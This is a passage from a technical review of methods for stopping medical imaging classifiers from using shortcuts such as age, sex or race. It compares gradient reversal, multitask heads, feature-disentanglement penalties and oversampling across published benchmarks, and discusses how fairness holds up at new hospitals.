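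Finally, they added the age head and trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 values of γ, some positive and some negative. They then froze each network's encoder and fitted a fresh head to predict age, because a fresh head can recover age information that the original head does not capture. They left out networks with an AUROC below 0.8 and calculated the rank correlation between the age error and separation. A larger error means less age information, so a shortcut should produce a negative correlation.

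To see whether the test responds to a known shortcut, the researchers also trained models on two altered datasets. They strengthened the link between older age and effusion in one by removing mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and they balanced the other by age.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUROC of ordinary models | Rank correlation | p-value |
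|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | 0.882 | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| More skewed | 11 years | 0.901 | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | About none | 0.883 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The correlation was strong where the researchers had planted a shortcut and absent where they had removed it. On the more skewed data, reversing the gradient roughly halved the separation and slightly lowered the AUROC. Balancing the data worked better because it made the models fairer than those trained on the original data and did not lower the AUROC.

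The result for the original data is harder to interpret, because networks with less age information were slightly fairer but also less accurate overall. Brown and colleagues count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance, because age does affect the risk of many diseases. By that definition, the original data are a borderline case, since the correlation between age information and unfairness was weak and the fairer networks lost accuracy.

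The experiment also shows that how much age information a network encodes is a poor guide to how much it uses. Among networks whose features held about the same amount of age information, predicting age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016 (a change of 1.6% per decade of age), and those trained on the more skewed data had 0.0384 (47% per decade).

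Brown and colleagues ran the same test for race on CheXpert, with an enlarged heart as the diagnosis and patients who identified as Black or White. They measured encoding by the AUROC for predicting race, so here a shortcut should give a positive correlation. The correlation was 0.47. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

The evidence for a shortcut was weaker in a model for skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Yet the correlation between encoding and unfairness was only −0.18, with a p-value of 0.075. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause, and suggest that a condition may look different in some groups or have less reliable labels there. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22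 that they accept as evidence of a shortcut in the effusion data. The p-value also depends on how many networks one trains, and the same correlation across 125 networks would have given a p-value just under 0.05, so the test is better at confirming a strong shortcut than at ruling out a weak one.

It also fails if changing γ does not vary the amount of encoded information over a wide range. In simulations, that amount sometimes varied greatly with the random starting weights alone, so the researchers advise checking that γ has a consistent effect before calculating any correlation. They also warn that the fairness measure is unreliable when subgroups are small.

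### Teaching a disease model race and sex

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, took the opposite approach and added heads to predict race and sex without reversing their gradients. They had already found that a new head could predict race from their frozen disease model, but this didn't show whether the model used race to detect disease.

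For example, suppose an encoder supplies features x₁ and x₂, the disease head adds them, and a race head subtracts one from the other. The race head could predict race perfectly from the same two features the disease head uses. But if the sum has the same distribution in every racial group, the disease prediction does not depend on race. We cannot distinguish this harmless case from one in which the disease and race scores rise together by fitting a race head to the frozen features.

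Glocker and colleagues trained one encoder with heads that predict disease, sex and race. If race were directly related to the disease predictions, the race and disease tasks should separate patients along similar directions in the feature space. To check this, they reduced the 1,024 features of both the multitask and the ordinary network to their main directions of variation and compared how patients from each group were distributed along them.

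Adding the heads hardly changed how well the network ranked patients. For pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.91 for Black patients with or without the heads. But teaching the encoder the attributes did change error rates at a fixed threshold, raising some and lowering others. The share of effusions detected fell from 79% to 74% in Black patients and rose from 84% to 86% in White patients, widening the gap from 5 to 12 percentage points. The false alarm rate went from 18% for women and 22% for men to 20% for both.

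Glocker and colleagues also swapped the training sets. Models trained on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR showed similar gaps on the same test images, although the two populations differ in racial make-up and in how common each disease is. They take this as a sign that many of the gaps come more from the make-up of the test set than from the model. Their conclusions are mainly about method, and they recommend combining resampled test sets, multitask training and inspection of the features.

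### Splitting the features in two

Feature disentanglement keeps the information about b but confines it to its own part of the features. The encoder's output is divided into z₁, which feeds the disease head, and z₂, which feeds the head for b. Training minimises

½ × (disease loss + loss for b) + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The head for b gives the attribute a place to go, and the penalty discourages the encoder from repeating it in z₁.

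Skewed data create a conflict here, as they do with gradient reversal. Suppose in the worked example that z₂ holds s, and that D is the mutual information between z₁ and z₂, which measures how much each reveals about the other. D is 0.69 if z₁ holds both c and s, but it is still 0.15 if z₁ holds only c, because c and s both follow the diagnosis. Suppose also that training minimizes the disease loss plus λ × D, and that z₁ must hold each sign in full or not at all. The best z₁ then keeps both signs, including the shortcut, when λ is below 0.63, only c when λ is between 0.63 and 1.25, and neither sign, so no information about the disease, when λ is above 1.25. Balancing the data first makes c and s independent, and holding only c is then best at any positive λ.

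### The 2026 benchmark

Müller and Berens compared several versions of this design, along with gradient reversal and oversampling, on three datasets. In the first, networks distinguished handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and b was stroke thickness. The second was their CheXpert task, where the label was pleural effusion and b was the patient's sex. In the third, networks detected drusen (deposits under the retina) in retinal scans, and b was a synthetic filter that suppressed a narrow band of spatial frequencies. In all three, b matched the label in 95% of the training images.

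They used three measures of dependence. Distance correlation compares the distances between patients in z₁ with those in z₂, and it is zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent. A second network, trained alongside the first, estimates mutual information. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the distributions of z₁ and z₂ differ.

The table gives the AUROC on test images with the correlation reversed. The last two columns, which are for CheXpert, show how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from z₁ (50% is ideal) and how long training took. Networks with gradient reversal have a single set of features, so for them the classifier used the whole set.

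| Method | Digits | Effusion | Drusen | Sex read from z₁ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, no penalty | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Gradient reversal and oversampling | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
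| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information and oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| Mean discrepancy and oversampling | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

The first row shows that giving b its own head and its own features is not enough to keep information about b out of the disease features. The patient's sex could still be predicted from the disease features 85% of the time, almost as often as from the features meant for sex (89%).

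On the chest X-rays, no method clearly beat oversampling. The two best scores were only 0.01 higher, less than the 0.03 to 0.05 by which results varied between training runs. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation to oversampling raised the score from 0.90 to 0.98 and made it far more consistent. Müller and Berens recommend that combination because it also trains quickly. Estimating mutual information needs no oversampling but is slow. On the digits, it took over eight hours, compared with a minute for the plain network.

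Distance correlation alone hardly helped on CheXpert (0.49), but with oversampling it reached 0.85. This may be because balancing removes the conflict between separating the parts and diagnosing the disease, as in the worked example. Gradient reversal without oversampling also got worse on CheXpert once b matched the label in more than 90% of cases, as expected if it discards signs of disease along with signs of sex.

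Mean discrepancy did worst. When it was combined with oversampling, stroke thickness could still be read from z₁ in 98% of the digits. Müller and Berens suspect that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that it does not measure dependence. Two identical copies of the same features are fully dependent, but they would incur almost no penalty because their distributions match.

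Müller and Berens also varied how often b matched the label in training. For the digits, no method helped much until the match rate passed 85%, and at 98% the best methods raised the AUROC on the reversed test by 0.25 to 0.30. For the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50. For effusion and sex, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Müller and Berens did not test a perfect correlation. The approach fails in that case because the two heads have identical targets, so there is no way to tell from the data which features belong in which part.

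### What separation costs on skewed data

The team's earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, also reported scores on validation images with the same skew as the training data. The table gives the AUROC for effusion, again with sex matching the diagnosis in 95% of cases.

| Method | Same skew as training | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
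| Two heads, no penalty | 0.985 | 0.458 |
| Distance correlation | 0.983 | 0.534 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.955 | 0.674 |
| Mutual information | 0.938 | 0.877 |

Methods that scored lower on skewed images scored higher when the correlation was reversed. A hospital that chose among these networks by their scores on its own skewed patient data would therefore pick the one that performs worst when the correlation reverses. Oversampling scored 0.798 on the reversed images, 0.08 below the mutual information method. This gap is much larger than in the 2026 benchmark. The earlier study used a larger network, and its ranking of the methods may not hold in general.

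### Several confounders at once

Removing one shortcut can leave a network free to use another. Fay and colleagues designed *MIMM-X* for this situation. It reserves one part of the features for the diagnosis and one for each confounder, then penalises the mutual information between the diagnosis part and all the confounder parts together. It also adjusts the weight of each loss during training, so that easy confounders do not interfere with learning the diagnosis.

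The first task was to tell younger from older people on brain scans. In 90% of training cases, both the person's sex and the study that supplied the scan matched the age group. The other two were to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert. Sex and age were both tied to the diagnosis in one of these, but only sex was tied to it in the other, where age and the presence of other lung disease kept their natural distributions. The table gives accuracy on images with the correlations reversed.

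| Method | Brain scans, two confounders | X-rays, two confounders | X-rays, three confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 27.2% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Penalty for one confounder at a time | 45.7% | 51.0% | – |
| Oversampling | 81.9% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| *MIMM-X* | 82.8% | 70.4% | 70.2% |

Penalising one confounder at a time left accuracy near or below chance, which suggests that the network kept using the other. *MIMM-X* outperformed oversampling each time, but by less than one percentage point. On brain scans without correlation, oversampling did better, at 87.3% against 82.6% for *MIMM-X*. Fay and colleagues note that oversampling more than tripled the number of training examples in that experiment, so their method may save computing time.

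The method's accuracy also depends on two components, adjustable loss weights and a second module that weights the confounders. On the reversed brain scans, accuracy was 54.0% without either and 33.2% with only the second module. The developer still has to list the confounders in advance, as with every method here.

### When removing b removes something useful

A listed attribute may also be worth keeping. Sex, for example, directly affects breast cancer risk. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's reliance on such an attribute should match its true effect rather than fall to zero. Gradient reversal and a separation penalty instead push the model towards holding no information about b, and only a limit on γ or λ keeps them from removing all of it.

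Even an attribute with no medical meaning can be hard to remove without losing useful information. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained networks to identify which of 41 sites had supplied a brain scan in a Parkinson's disease collection. Accuracy was 85%, and standardising the brightness of the scans did not lower it. Networks given maps of only each brain's shape still reached 54%. Whether a person had Parkinson's contributed significantly to identifying the site, so a network that erased everything related to the site would probably lose signs of the disease too.

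Removal of an attribute is also hard to confirm. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 shortcut detectors on features from seven image encoders, some of them recent medical models. Three of the detectors gave false positives on every artificial dataset that contained no shortcut. Of the other ten, only three to five flagged sex in the CheXpert features, although sex is among the easiest attributes to read from a chest X-ray. A negative result from one detector is therefore weak evidence that an attribute has been removed.

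### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

Yang and colleagues tested whether these corrections still work on data from other sources. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to predict four labels, using ordinary training, oversampling, group DRO, two forms of gradient reversal and a general method for improving robustness, then tested them on five other X-ray collections. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often the model missed a diagnosis or, for the label "no finding", how often it wrongly predicted that label.

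Within MIMIC-CXR, ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Gradient reversal and group DRO could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. For "no finding", however, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, meaning that the reliability of a given predicted risk differed more between groups.

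The gains often disappeared on other datasets. Networks that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were reliably more accurate on the other datasets, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness on MIMIC-CXR and fairness on the other datasets was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the others. Of 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had weak positive ones. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* (2023) reached the same conclusion with five correction methods and five external hospitals.

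One reason is that moving a model to a new hospital can harm one group of patients more than another. A network trained on CheXpert was almost perfectly fair between the sexes on that data, but it lost that fairness when it was moved to MIMIC-CXR, where the share of ill patients it wrongly labelled as having no finding rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Removing b can still help. Across 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute, choosing the network whose features encoded the attribute least gave smaller fairness gaps at the new hospital than choosing the network that was fairest at the original one. Gradient reversal gave the smallest average gap of the six methods. The published p-values for these comparisons are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of each average, which would overstate the evidence from 42 cases. The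 direction of the results still makes sense, because a network can equalise its error rates at one hospital by offsetting one group's disadvantage with an adjustment that suits only that hospital's patients. A network that barely encodes the attribute is less able to make such an adjustment.

Yang and colleagues also found that, within MIMIC-CXR, networks that encoded an attribute more strongly were less fair, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 for the five combinations they highlight. This is compatible with the finding that encoding is a poor guide to use. More encoding tends to go with more unfairness among networks trained on the same data for the same diagnosis, but the skew differs between datasets, so the same amount of encoding can do a great deal of harm in one and almost none in another.

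### What each design asks of a hospital

Like oversampling, a head that predicts b requires a record of the attribute and some patients who break the pattern. Oversampling did about as well on chest X-rays and takes less work, so a hospital with the necessary data should try it first. Adding a separation penalty is worthwhile if the attribute can still be predicted from z₁ after oversampling.

Frozen transfer from an unbiased task needs neither during training. It can also reduce reliance on shortcuts that nobody has listed, provided they are unrelated to the source labels. But the hospital must trust that the source task is unbiased. Testing for b reveals when an attribute head has failed, while a biased source task can go unnoticed.

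The designs can be combined, although none of these studies did so. The head for b does not have to be trained on the skewed patients. If the pneumonia data include a record of pacemakers, a developer could reverse the pacemaker head's gradient while training the encoder on pneumonia, then freeze the encoder and fit the heart-failure head. Pacemakers and pneumonia are unrelated in those data, so removing information about pacemakers from the encoder should remove few of the signs of disease it has learned.
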